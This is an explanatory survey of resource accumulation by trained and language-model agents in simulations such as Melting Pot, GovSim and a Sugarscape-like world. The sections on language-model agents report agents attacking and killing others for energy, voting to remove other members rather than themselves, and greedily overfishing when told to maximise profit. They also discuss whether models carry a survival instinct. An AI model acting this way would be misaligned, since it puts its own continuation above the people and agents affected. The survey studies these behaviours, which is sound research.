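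DeepMind's researchers built Melting Pot to test how trained agents cope with partners they have never met. The project's announcement, *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), gives two reasons why a technology such as self-driving cars may struggle outside the place where it was developed. The physical surroundings may change, for example in weather or lighting, or the other agents may behave differently, which is the problem Melting Pot tests.

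The accompanying paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), sums up the design as

substrate + background population = scenario.

The substrate is the map, the objects and the rules. Agents train in it together, for a billion steps in the published experiments. Melting Pot then tests them, without further training, in the same substrate with a background population of bots they have not met. The score is the average reward of the agents under test.

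The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and changed some rules that affect what resources are worth. In both versions, agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99.

Melting Pot has an unintended advantage for studying acquisition, because researchers can change what a resource is worth by swapping the background population, without changing the rules. But the scores record only reward, so they rarely show what agents collected or how long they kept it.

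### Apples that grow from other apples

In Commons Harvest, players walk around a field and eat apples for 1 point each. They can't carry apples, so an apple has no further use to the player that picks it. But the apples left on the field help eaten ones nearby grow back. On each step, an eaten apple has a 2.5 per cent chance of regrowing if three or more apples remain within two tiles, 0.5 per cent with two, 0.1 per cent with one and zero with none, so an isolated patch never recovers once players strip it.

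Leibo and colleagues trace this rule to work by Janssen and colleagues in 2010, which Perolat and colleagues adapted for multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2017.

The table shows what a patch of five apple tiles would produce if a lone player always left a fixed number of apples standing and ate any new one as soon as it appeared. The tiles form a plus sign, so every tile is within two tiles of every other. The figures are calculated from the regrowth odds and ignore walking time.

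| Apples left standing | Apples regrown per 1,000 steps | Discounted value of eating them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 50 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all five apples are uneaten, a player that eats two and leaves three can expect 2 points now and 4.95 later, or 6.95 in total. Eating all five earns only 5. Leaving three apples rather than two gives up 1 point now but adds 3.46 to the value of future harvests. Leaving a fourth is less useful, because it takes up a tile where another apple could grow and does not speed up regrowth.

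Even with no rivals, an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 would learn to eat the last apple in a three-apple patch. Leibo and colleagues note that a lone player has no incentive to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of an episode, and this is true for total reward. A player that finds one apple early in a 1,000-step episode and waits for the patch to recover to three can expect to eat more than 30 apples by the end. But training raises discounted reward, and by that measure the same plan is worth only about 0.84, less than the 1 point for eating the apple at once.

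Restraint is much harder to justify when rivals can take the apples. If a patch has three apples left and the chance that another player strips it is above about 0.65 per cent per step, a player does better to eat all three immediately. Sixteen players shared the open version of the game in 2021, so the real risk was probably far higher.

Leaving an apple uneaten is a kind of saving, since the player gives up a point now for more points later. But the player does not own the apple, and anyone who walks past can eat it, so the apple can have high value to the group and almost none to the player that left it.

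Agapiou and colleagues report that their self-interested baseline agents do not harvest sustainably in the open version of Commons Harvest. The researchers also trained "prosocial" agents, which shared all reward equally, and these got the best results in two of the game's three versions. Agents might strip patches because they haven't learned how regrowth works or because they expect others to harvest them first. The success of shared reward favours the second explanation, because the regrowth rule was the same for both kinds of agent.

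### Guarding the orchard

The closed version of Commons Harvest puts apples in rooms with a single entrance. Every player has a beam that temporarily removes another player from the game, so one player inside a room can keep the rest out. That player in effect owns the apples there, although the game has no property rules. Because the risk of theft is then close to zero, leaving three apples in each patch is again the better policy.

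Agapiou and colleagues credit Perolat and colleagues (2017) with observing that exclusion turns one difficult shared problem into several easier ones, each for a single agent. They add that agents learn to harvest sustainably more easily if they first learn to exclude others. Players could instead take turns in the rooms and share the apples more evenly, but the researchers have never seen agents learn to do this on their own.

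Guarding a room brings no reward in itself, so its value is instrumental, like that of blocking a passage with houses in the AI Economist. Some bots in the closed version guard rooms, driving other players off and harvesting sustainably once they have a room.

The evidence is weaker for the partnership version, where two players must cooperate to guard the two entrances to the apples. The designers trained some of the bots with a large penalty for crossing the middle of the room. These bots stay at their own entrance at least partly because of that penalty, not just because guarding the entrance brings them more apples.

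### A clean river

The seven players in Clean Up also eat apples for 1 point each, but the apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Pollution builds up at a constant rate, and a player has to leave the orchard and stand near the water to remove it. Leibo and colleagues credit the game to Hughes and colleagues (2018).

Players get no reward for cleaning itself. Suppose a player cleans the river instead of picking four apples, and the other players eat those apples. The cleaning makes 14 more apples grow, and each of the seven players eats two of them. The group gains 14 points, but the cleaner gains 2 and loses 4. A self-interested agent should stay in the orchard and hope that somebody else cleans. If the players share all reward equally, each of them, including the cleaner, gains 2 points from the same work.

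In both versions of Melting Pot, only prosocial agents, which all receive the same reward, learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. Across the whole collection, however, prosocial agents scored lower than self-interested ones, partly because sharing reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

A clean river is a stock with instrumental value, but it is poorly suited to studying accumulation. Nobody can carry it away or keep its benefit, cleaning is useless once the water is clean, and pollution soon builds up again. Agapiou and colleagues say that apples grow fastest when two players clean at the same time, so most of the group has no reason to be at the river.

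The value of cleaning also depends on who else is playing. In one scenario, three tested agents join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning regardless of what the agents do, so the agents have nothing to gain by helping. In another, a single bot joins six tested agents and cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning. The second agent to start cleaning also prompts the bot to clean, so its work is worth more than the pollution it removes itself.

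In a related game, Externality Mushrooms, red mushrooms reward only the player that eats them, while green ones reward everyone and help more mushrooms grow. Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023) tested a trained agent with different companions in *marl-jax*, a software package for training agents in Melting Pot. The agent scored 547.7 on average when it joined four bots that preferred green mushrooms, but only 13.2 with four that preferred red, so most of the mushrooms' value to this agent came from what its neighbours ate.

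### Items that set a strategy

More than a dozen substrates have names ending in "in the Matrix". In these, players collect coloured items, then meet in pairs and receive reward according to a classic two-player game such as the prisoner's dilemma. The items themselves give no reward. Each colour corresponds to a strategy, and the share of that colour among a player's items sets the strategy's weight in the player's next encounter.

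In the prisoner's dilemma version, green items stand for cooperation and red ones for defection. A player's reward depends on both players' choices.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

Most players hold a mixture of colours, and the game averages the table over both mixtures. For this table, the result simplifies to

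reward = 3q + d,

where q is the share of green items in the other player's inventory and d is the share of red in one's own.

Under the 2.0 rules everyone starts with one item of each colour, so d is 1/2. The first extra red item raises it to 2/3, which adds 0.17 to the reward from the next encounter. The second adds 0.08, the third 0.05, and the tenth less than 0.01. An agent with ten red and ten green items plays exactly like one with a single item of each. A large stock can also be a disadvantage, because an agent with many red items needs many green ones before it can switch to cooperation.

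In the 2021 version, inventories in most of these games started empty, so a single red item was enough for full defection. A second red item was useless, like the second axe in the earlier example.

The two versions also differ in how long items last. In the 2021 version, the player with the lower reward lost its items and left the game for 200 steps. In some of these games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the winner kept its items and could use them again. In 2.0, both players lose all their items after every encounter. Trained agents in the two-player versions of these games usually have more than 50 encounters per episode, so they have little time to collect items between encounters.

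Mehta and colleagues compared IMPALA, a standard learning method, with OPRE, a method intended for unfamiliar partners, on the 2021 version of the prisoner's dilemma. IMPALA scored 106.9 in training, compared with 38.2 for OPRE, and did better in all ten test scenarios. These scores don't show which items the agents preferred, because an agent can raise its score by defecting against cooperators, finding partners that cooperate in return, or having more encounters.

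In 2021, some prosocial agents did well in training on a stag hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but a player that cooperates alone gets nothing. They did much worse in the tests because they had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Melting Pot 2.0, under the new rules, prosocial agents were among the best in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers have kept using these games to study how agents play with unfamiliar partners. In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) used Clean Up and five of the matrix games. They saved earlier versions of their agents, ranked them by score and had the agents train with a random mixture of them. They report that this improved performance by up to 402 per cent on average. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains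 agents on five of the same six games and tests them on the sixth. Players in these games can build up very little, so progress in them is weak evidence about whether agents would accumulate anything.

### Walls that keep paying

Territory is the clearest exception to the pattern of eating and starting again. Players claim walls by painting them in their colour. Under the 2.0 rules the paint takes 25 steps to dry, after which the wall has a 1 per cent chance on each step of giving its owner a reward. The owner does not have to stand next to it or do anything else.

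If each payment is 1 point, the discounted value of a newly claimed wall that its owner never loses is about

0.01 × (0.99²⁵ + 0.99²⁶ + 0.99²⁷ + …) = 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78.

In the 2021 version, a claimed wall gave no reward for the first 100 steps, so it was worth only about 0.37 points to agents in training. The rule change roughly doubled that value, although the total reward a wall could give over 1,000 steps rose only from 9 points to 9.75.

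A player's tenth wall yields as much reward as the first. There is no limit on how many walls a player can own, and the player doesn't need a second resource to use them. A player with spare time should therefore keep claiming walls until 25 steps before the end of the game, when new paint will no longer dry in time.

The need to defend a wall is the main limit on its value. Another player can paint over a wall, or destroy it for good by hitting it twice with a beam. A player hit twice is out for the rest of the episode, and others can claim all its walls. If a wall has a 1 per cent chance of being lost on each step, its value falls from 0.78 to about 0.30. A larger territory is also harder to watch, so each additional wall may put the others at slightly more risk.

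A claimed wall is the closest thing to capital in these five games. It takes time to become productive, then repeatedly earns its owner points without being used up. But the points are reward, which a player can't use to buy more walls. Most of a wall's value is therefore reward value, like that of a large stock of coin in the AI Economist.

Attacking a neighbour brings no direct reward. A player that removes a neighbour with ten walls and repaints them all gains about 7.8 points in discounted reward, before accounting for the time this takes and the risk of being hit. In the version called Rooms, each player starts in its own room and has to permanently destroy walls to invade another. The attacker also leaves its own room undefended.

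Some agents learned to attack without being directly rewarded for it. Agapiou and colleagues describe bots that often invade their neighbours' territory and claim their walls. These bots had the normal reward, but trained alongside others that got a bonus for using the beam. This is good evidence that agents can learn aggression because it is useful around the agents they train with. It is weaker evidence that ordinary competition for walls would have made them aggressive, since the researchers used the bonus to create the original attackers. Other bots in the collection claim a moderate territory and mostly tolerate their neighbours.

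In one version of Territory, an agent trained specifically to face four of the aggressive bots did no better than an agent that acted at random. Walls have little value to an agent that can't keep them, even if they give a lot of reward.

The most useful scenario for studying acquisition puts one tested agent among players that do nothing. The agent can take as many walls as it has time to reach, and Agapiou and colleagues say it would be rational to claim even the whole map. In Rooms, most trained agents did better than the random agent in this scenario, but some did worse. Those agents had trained among neighbours that could shoot back, and may never have learned to claim the walls of an empty room next door. The extra walls would have been worth a lot to an agent acting optimally, but these agents made little use of them.

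Reward is also more informative in Territory than elsewhere in Melting Pot. A player that scores 50 points in 1,000 steps has held an average of about five walls that produce reward. In Commons Harvest, the same score shows how many apples the player ate, but not whether it left any to regrow.

### Tokens that triple when given away

Players in Gift Refinements pick up tokens and can consume them at any time for 1 point each. A player can also give a raw token to another player, who receives three refined tokens. If a refined token is given away, the recipient gets three tokens of the highest grade, which players can still pass on but can't refine further. The game is modelled on the trust game from behavioural economics, in which one person sends money to another, the amount triples and the recipient decides how much to return.

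Suppose Ann has one raw token. If she consumes it, she gets 1 point. If she gives it to Ben, he receives three refined tokens, and if he then gives one back, she receives three of the highest grade while he keeps two refined ones. Discounted over two steps, her three tokens are worth 2.94 points, so the gift is worthwhile if the chance that Ben gives one back is more than about one in three. With around ten gifts back and forth, they could turn the original token into nine and split them five and four.

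The tokens do well on the four questions. They bring no reward until a player consumes them, they don't spoil, nobody can steal them, and a player can hold up to 15 of each of the three grades. But a player has little reason to hold them unless it expects to trade gifts, because waiting brings no gain and loses 1 per cent of the tokens' value with every step. A player also can't consume some tokens and save the rest, because consuming uses up all of them.

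A token is worth keeping only while the player looks for a partner or waits for a gift in return, so its value is instrumental and depends on trust. Some bots in the tests give tokens away, but the researchers trained them with an incentive to give, so they do not show that agents discover this value for themselves. Agapiou and colleagues do not mention how agents did in this game in their summary of results.

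### Is it all immediate reward?

In Melting Pot, an apple that a player eats only gives points, but most other resources do more than that. The simplest objection to using Melting Pot for research on accumulation, that its agents just pick things up for points, is therefore mostly wrong.

| Resource | Pays reward itself? | Converts into later reward? | Is more still useful? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
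| Standing apple | Only when eaten | Yes, by helping others regrow | Up to three close together | Until any player eats it |
| Clean river | No | Yes, through apple growth | Until the water is clean | Pollution builds up all the time |
| Matrix item (2.0) | No | Yes, in the next encounter | Hardly, after the first few | Until the next encounter |
| Claimed wall | Yes, once the paint is dry | Only through its own payments | Yes, if the player can defend it | Until a rival takes or destroys it |
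| Gift token | Only when consumed | Yes, by consuming or exchanging it | Up to 15 of each grade | Until consumed or given away |

Version 2.0 added other goods that players can carry before using them, including acorns and, in a game called Fruit Market, fruit for trading. Another game, Factory of the Commons, has a simple example of a productive stock. Three players feed blue cubes into machines to produce apples, and no new cubes ever appear. One kind of machine turns a cube into two apples, while the other turns it into one apple and gives the cube back.

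If a player needs ten steps to work the second machine and eats the first apple at once, a single cube can produce apples worth about 10.5 points after discounting, compared with 2 points from the first machine. Agapiou and colleagues point out that an agent whose partners already use the sustainable machines could use up all but one of the remaining cubes, then rely on the last. It is therefore worth keeping one cube and eating the rest, unless another player might take the one in reserve. A partner that wastes cubes gives the agent a reason to protect its own supply.

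One of the Chemistry substrates shows a risk of rewarding agents for holding things. Players carry molecules and earn reward by setting off reactions, some of which keep going and produce food. The map also contains "distractor" molecules, which give a small, steady reward to any player holding one. Agents learn very easily to pick one up and hold it, and often have great difficulty learning anything better afterwards.

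## Language-model agents in simulated resource economies

The trained agents described so far all learned from rewards in their simulated worlds. If one gathered wood, doing so had probably increased its reward at some point in training. A language-model agent is instead a program that sends a large language model a text description of the situation and a request for the next action (the prompt), then carries out the model's answer. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and its developer has usually trained it further to follow instructions. In the studies below, nobody trained it in the simulated world.

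A language-model agent may save money because people in novels and economics textbooks do, or because its prompt mentions hunger. It may just as easily spend everything in a world where saving would be beneficial. Calculating the value of one more unit, as in the earlier sections, requires a reward function, which these agents often lack. A researcher can choose a goal, such as staying alive, and calculate what one more unit of food is worth for it, but the agent may not be pursuing that goal.

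Language-model agents have one advantage in that they can read the rules. Entrants in the 2023 Neural MMO competition found that their agents struggled to learn what gold was for. A language model whose prompt says that a wand costs 5 gold can immediately infer that gold is useful for buying one.

### One economy, two kinds of agent

Dizaji ran two versions of the economy with tradable houses and building skill. One used the trained agents already described, and the other used Concordia, a DeepMind library for simulations in which language models play the characters. In the Concordia version, Alice, Bob and Ellen are skilled builders, while Charlie, Dorothy and Jim are novices. They have much the same choices as the trained agents.

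A Concordia agent chooses each action by answering three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation. It does not maximise a reward. Another program built on a language model, the game master, decides the outcome of each action. It tracks everyone's inventory and can reject impossible actions, such as spending money that a character does not have. In this study it also set the taxes, to promote either equality or productivity.

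When the game master aimed for equality, the characters built slightly more houses and traded slightly more skill under the Full-Utilitarian system, where the government decides without a vote. When it aimed for productivity, they built and traded most under the Full-Libertarian system, where each agent's taxes go to the materials it prefers. The trained agents had the highest ratio of building to trading under the Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian system. The two sets of results are hard to compare because those for the characters are counts and those for the trained agents are ratios. Dizaji also ran each setting only once.

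Dizaji concludes that both kinds of agent could partly work out the rules of their world and plan accordingly. The activity counts are weak evidence of planning by the language-model agents, because an agent can adequately answer Concordia's third question with "A skilled builder in this town builds houses" without considering future income. The characters also have a component that tracks hunger, thirst, fatigue and pain, although wood and houses relieve none of these. A character might therefore save coin to buy food, even though the economy has none.

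Dizaji plots what each character held at the end of a run but does not discuss these inventories or test other wordings of the prompts. Dizaji also does not name the language model in the text or explain there what happens to a character that runs out of coin.

### Workers who cannot save

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, studied the AI Economist's tax problem with up to 100 workers, all run by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. Each worker has an invented biography and chooses how many hours to work per week, from 0 to 100. Its goal is to maximise a stated utility. In the simpler of two versions, the utility formula is much like the AI Economist's, but it uses a worker's after-tax income in the current step instead of its whole stock of coin. Past income therefore adds nothing to a worker's current utility. The rules also give workers nothing to buy, store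 or run out of.

The study is still useful because it shows a way for language-model agents to respond to reward without any change to the model. The prompt lists the results of a worker's earlier choices and adds hints, such as that the worker should work more because working less lowered its utility. After a tax change, the workers' utility settled within about 120 steps. Because the hints supply much of the reasoning, this is only modest evidence that the model worked out what was good for it.

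In the second version, the language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax policy, and its judgments depend on the worker's biography. Entrepreneurs became dissatisfied when they worked more than 50 hours, while teachers stayed satisfied over a wide range of hours. If a researcher added savings to this economy, a worker with a thrifty biography might save even if it had no use for the money.

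### Fish in the lake and fish in store

GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*, is closer to Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. In its main scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, but the lake collapses permanently if fewer than 5 tons remain. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Each simulation lasts 12 months, and the agents can talk after each harvest.

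If the group takes 50 tons a month, the lake stays full and each agent catches 120 tons over the year. If the group empties the lake in the first month, each agent gets 20. Even a selfish agent catches more by holding back when the others do. If the four others take 10 tons each, it could take the remaining 60 at once, but that is half the 120 it would get by taking 10 every month.

Several models, including Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku, ended every run with an average of 20 units per agent, which means they used up the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, averaging 66 units per agent and making the resource last all year in 53.3 per cent of runs. A caught fish has no later use in this game, and an agent does not die if it catches none, so these totals measure restraint rather than saving.

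The agents probably overfished because they could not work out the consequences. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a harvest on its own, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test kept the resource going much longer. Telling the agents in one sentence how much the group could take before stocks fell made the resource last four months longer on average and raised each agent's catch by 29 units. A greedy agent with foresight would use that information as much as a cooperative one would, so the improvement mainly suggests that the agents had lacked it.

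Piatti and colleagues tried to write instructions that encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), a later study of GovSim, describes the agents' individual goals less neutrally, as maximising their consumption and survival. A stated goal does seem to matter. When one GPT-4o agent joined an established group with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, the average catch fell from 66 to 34.8 units and the agents' shares became less equal. The newcomer also had not seen the first three months, so its goal may not explain all of the difference.

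Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave stored fish a use. Each agent needs 7 units per round and draws on its stored fish if it catches less. If it still falls short, it leaves the game permanently. The agents can also write laws as short programs and vote on them. Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. With plenty of fish and no laws, the game lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs.

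In a harsher version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units per round, while five agents need 35. Even when the agents could make laws, only 1 of 40 runs finished without anyone starving. Rehm then started the group with a shared treasury of 100 units, which the agents could hand out only by passing a law. With the treasury, 11 of 40 runs finished without starvation, and all five agents remained in 10 of them. Giving the models more time to reason also raised the number to 11, but in all of those runs the group avoided starvation by removing members.

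The treasury experiment comes close to measuring the on-policy value of a stock. For these agents, 100 units in the treasury raised the rate of finishing without starvation by 25 percentage points, from 2.5% to 27.5%. The units would probably have been much more valuable under optimal play, because a well-managed lake would leave a shortfall of only 7 units per round, which the treasury could cover for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. But agents in most of these runs overfished until the lake collapsed, and five agents without a lake would use up 100 units in less than three rounds.

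The agents received this stock rather than building it. A milder version tests saving more directly, because agents must save from good early harvests for later rounds, when the lake supplies only 32.5 units per round. Only 5 per cent of groups avoided starvation, with or without laws. Overfishing was common here too, so these failures do not show whether the agents tried to save.

### A grant that stayed unspent

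*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much money agents keep. In its simulated district of Pokhara, Nepal, 100 language-model agents earn wages, buy food and in some cases run businesses. In one experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Nearly 13 simulated days later, they still held 96.7 per cent of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could easily be chance. People typically spend between 20 and 50 per cent of a windfall.

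Regmi and colleagues describe the agents as "savers rather than spenders", but the agents had little need for the money. Those without a grant spent about 1,900 rupees over the same period, and the median agent in the ordinary version of the town had about 24,000. At that rate, 24,000 rupees would last more than five months without wages, and the run had less than two weeks left. The extra 5,000 rupees was clearly a surplus, but the agents did not have to do anything to keep it.

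The agents may have carried on as before. They kept inviting others to talk even though 97 per cent of their invitations failed, usually because they were already in too many conversations. They received clear error messages with this explanation thousands of times without noticeably changing their behaviour, so they might also fail to respond to a larger bank balance.

The choice of language model had a large effect on agents' wealth. The grant experiment used Qwen3.8-27B, but in other runs Regmi and colleagues replaced it with gpt-oss-20b, and median wealth fell by 22.9 per cent under the same rules. This supports the idea that agents bring their economic habits into the simulation. The drop could also reflect lower competence, since gpt-oss-20b's attempts at economic actions failed about twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, although only six matched pairs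 of runs tested this.

The paper does not include the agents' prompt or describe any penalty for running out of money. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding business owners that they can raise wages, to see whether money then circulates, but did not test this.

### Energy without a stated goal

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that forage for sugar. Their agents lose 2 energy when they move and 1 when they stay still, gain 50 when they step onto an energy source, and die when they run out of energy. The prompt explains these rules but sets no goal. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

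GPT-4.1, foraging alone, collected nearly 3,000 energy in 200 steps. Moving on every step would have used only 400. The agent could not yet reproduce or share, so most of this energy had no use within the run. This is the strongest example in these studies of what looks like accumulation far beyond need. But the printed prompt does not mention when the run will end, so a reserve might seem sensible to an agent that expects to go on living. The agent also had little else to do, and each source provided 25 times the energy that a step used.

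Once agents could use 150 energy to reproduce, most GPT-4o-mini agents did so soon after they had enough. A substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. In another experiment, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, but GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

An agent's written plans can also differ from its actions. In one printed example, an agent with 343 energy could see ten energy sources, the nearest of which was two moves away. Its notes described it as "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation", but it stayed where it was. Its notes from the previous three steps were nearly identical. The agent may have had a good reason to wait, but it looks more like a model producing the language of a resource-gathering game than one that wants more energy.

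The clearest test put two agents next to each other with 20 energy each and no energy sources. Either could kill the other and take its energy, which would keep the attacker alive for at most about 20 more steps. The researchers then repeated the trials with "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt. The table shows the share of trials in which agents attacked or shared energy.

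| Model | Attack, original prompt | Attack, game prompt | Share, original prompt | Share, game prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

The other four models never attacked under either prompt.

### A drive to acquire, or a part to play?

The studies differ in the goals they give agents and in whether a stock could keep an agent going.

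| Study | Goal in the prompt | Does running out end the agent? | What the agent can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizaji | To earn income | Not described | Materials, houses and coin |
| Karten and colleagues | To maximise a stated utility | It cannot run out | Nothing |
| Piatti and colleagues | Meant to be neutral, except for the newcomer | No, but an empty lake ends all fishing | Its catch, which has no later use |
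| Rehm | Varied in a voting test | Yes | Savings, and sometimes a shared treasury |
| Regmi and colleagues | Not printed | Not described | Money |
| Masumori and Ikegami | None | Yes | Energy |

Masumori and Ikegami argue that language models absorb something like a survival instinct from human writing. In their simulation, agents foraged and fought although nobody told them to survive. Replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference. Rehm's agents also tended to protect themselves. With seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for a law they had proposed if it would remove them rather than another agent. Agents running Qwen 3.5 122B supported their own laws 85 per cent of the time when the law would remove another agent, and 3 per cent of the time when it would remove the agent that proposed it.

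The other explanation is that the agents follow the scenario in their prompt. Masumori and Ikegami's prompt is almost entirely about energy, death and killing others for their energy. A model that continues this story naturally will gather energy and may well fight over it, even if it has no lasting tendency to do either.

The game sentence is the best available test of these explanations for resources, because it changed the wording but not the rules or the energy at stake. Models with a fixed drive to get energy should have attacked as often with the sentence as without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but GPT-4o attacked much less often, which suggests that it had no such drive. Masumori and Ikegami instead argue that GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its earlier aggression reflected a survival instinct. That is possible if the model fights only when it takes the threat to be real. But the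 result also fits a model that was playing a desperate survivor and switched to playing a good sport when told it was in a game.

The sample is also small. The reported averages imply six trials per model and prompt, so GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. An exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, so the drop could be due to chance.

Another of their experiments counts against a general survival drive, at least in some models. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, though it always complied when the path was safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept attacking in a "game" to prolong its life, complied every time despite the poison.

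Rehm ran a much larger test of wording, with 5,760 ballots. Each model voted on the same law, which removed one agent, while Rehm varied the scarcity of fish, who would be removed and a short note added to the prompt. One sentence of framing could change support for an agent's own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Support for self-removal under five of the notes differed by no more than 9 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but by nearly 90 under fatal scarcity. The agents' votes therefore depended on both the scarcity of fish and the wording of the prompt.

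Some of these notes told agents to put the community or themselves first, so the change in votes is unsurprising. It shows that instructions can override any tendency a model has, but not that the model has none. Neither wording test measured how much agents gather. An agent that kills for its neighbour's last 20 energy is trying to survive an emergency, which is different from stockpiling when it already has enough. A good next test would be to try the game sentence in the foraging world where GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000.

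## Rule changes and control experiments for studying acquisition

To study accumulation, a researcher needs a resource that gives no reward itself but helps meet a need that the agent can't foresee. It also helps to know exactly how much of the resource is worth having. A small invented example has all these features, and its numbers can guide rule changes in the three platforms.

### Four goods and a coin

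Suppose an agent has ten steps to prepare. On each step it can gather one unit of timber, clay, wool or salt, or earn one coin. The simulation then picks one of the four goods at random to be in demand. Each unit of that good gives a reward of 3, up to ten units, and a shop sells it for 2 coins a unit. Coins and the other three goods give no reward.

| How the agent spends its ten steps | Good unknown | Good known in advance |
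|---|---|---|
| Gathering goods | 7.5 on average | 30 |
| Earning coins | 15 | 15 |

If the agent gathers a unit without knowing which good it will need, the unit has a one in four chance of being the right kind, so it is worth 0.75 on average. Ten coins always buy five units of the right good. The agent should therefore earn coins when it doesn't know what it will need, and gather the good directly when it does.

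The example also isolates option value. Suppose the agent starts with two extra coins. If it doesn't know the good, it ends up with 12 coins instead of ten and earns 18 instead of 15, so the gift is worth 3. If it does know the good, it can gather all ten units and earn 30 with or without the gift. The gift therefore has value only because the agent doesn't know the good. This holds only if there is enough time to gather all ten units. With only five steps, the gift would be worth 3 whether or not the agent knew the good.

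Twenty coins buy all ten units, so any coins beyond 20 are useless. An agent with 30 steps to prepare should earn 20 coins and then stop, if each step of work reduces its reward slightly, say by 0.1. Without that penalty, the agent would have no reason to stop at 20.

Coins are the better preparation only if a unit costs less than 4 coins. At 5 coins a unit, a coin is worth 0.6 and a unit gathered blind is worth 0.75. Gathering is then the better choice, even though coins keep all four goods within reach and Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal.

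A researcher can also give the agent a hint. If the hint makes one good 60 per cent likely, ten units of it are worth 18 on average, more than the 15 from coins. If the hint makes it only 40 per cent likely, they are worth 12. The agent should therefore switch from coins to that good at 50 per cent, and a trained agent that switches near that point has probably learned what coins are for.

### Gather-Trade-Build: a goal drawn midway

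The main change to the AI Economist is to remove coin from the utility formula. This leaves only the penalty for labour, so agents need another reason to work. At step 500, halfway through the episode, the simulation could choose one material at random and reward agents for each unit they deliver. Dizaji's variant with iron and soil already has four materials to choose from. A shop outside the economy should sell the materials at a fixed price, since other agents might have none to sell.

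The offer also has to close soon after the draw, perhaps within 20 steps. Otherwise an agent could do nothing for 500 steps, see which material is in demand and then gather it.

Agents earn coin by building houses, and each house uses one wood and one stone. If the shop charges as much for a unit as an agent earns from one house, the agent uses two gathered materials to buy each unit, similar to the price of 2 in the example. But the least skilled agent earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2, so no single price gives them the same choice. The simplest solution is to give all agents the same building skill, although they would then have less reason to divide the work between gatherers and builders.

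The reward must also be large enough to outweigh the labour, which is at least 3.15 per house for an agent that gathers its own materials. With a discount factor of 0.998, a reward at step 500 has about 37 per cent of its full value when discounted to the start. A reward of 10 per unit would therefore outweigh the labour for a house built at the start, but a reward of 8 would not.

Discounting also encourages agents to put off saving, because the labour for a house counts for less the later they do it, while the reward arrives at the same time. A good policy might therefore build most of its houses shortly before the draw, starting earlier only because materials grow back slowly, so an agent with no coin at step 200 may still be planning well.

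The most serious side effect is that agents may learn to do nothing. This is a risk even in the original economy, where a house pays at once, and here the first reward comes after 500 steps. Phasing in the labour penalty, as Zheng and colleagues did, should still help. A designer could also begin training with a draw at step 20 and gradually move it to later steps.

The change would also make the economy less useful for studying taxes, because productivity and equality are both measures of coin, which agents would no longer want for its own sake. Starting without taxes would be best, since sharing the revenue equally gives coin to agents that saved nothing.

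### Neural MMO: removing rewards and limits

Researchers can already replace Neural MMO's reward with their own. Suarez and colleagues' 2021 version lets users write a reward function with full access to the game state. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) added the task system, which can give each agent or team its own goal and reward. Researchers can therefore easily remove every bonus for gathering items or gold.

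However, the task itself can bring back such a bonus. The code that checks a task returns a number from 0 to 1, so agents can earn reward for partial progress. One built-in condition, FullyArmed, requires a given number of teammates to have a hat, top, bottom, weapon and ammunition of a certain level. If agents earn part of the reward for each item, they are rewarded for acquiring things. It would be better to reward them only for succeeding at a task where equipment helps but is not the goal, such as defeating a strong character or reaching a distant place.

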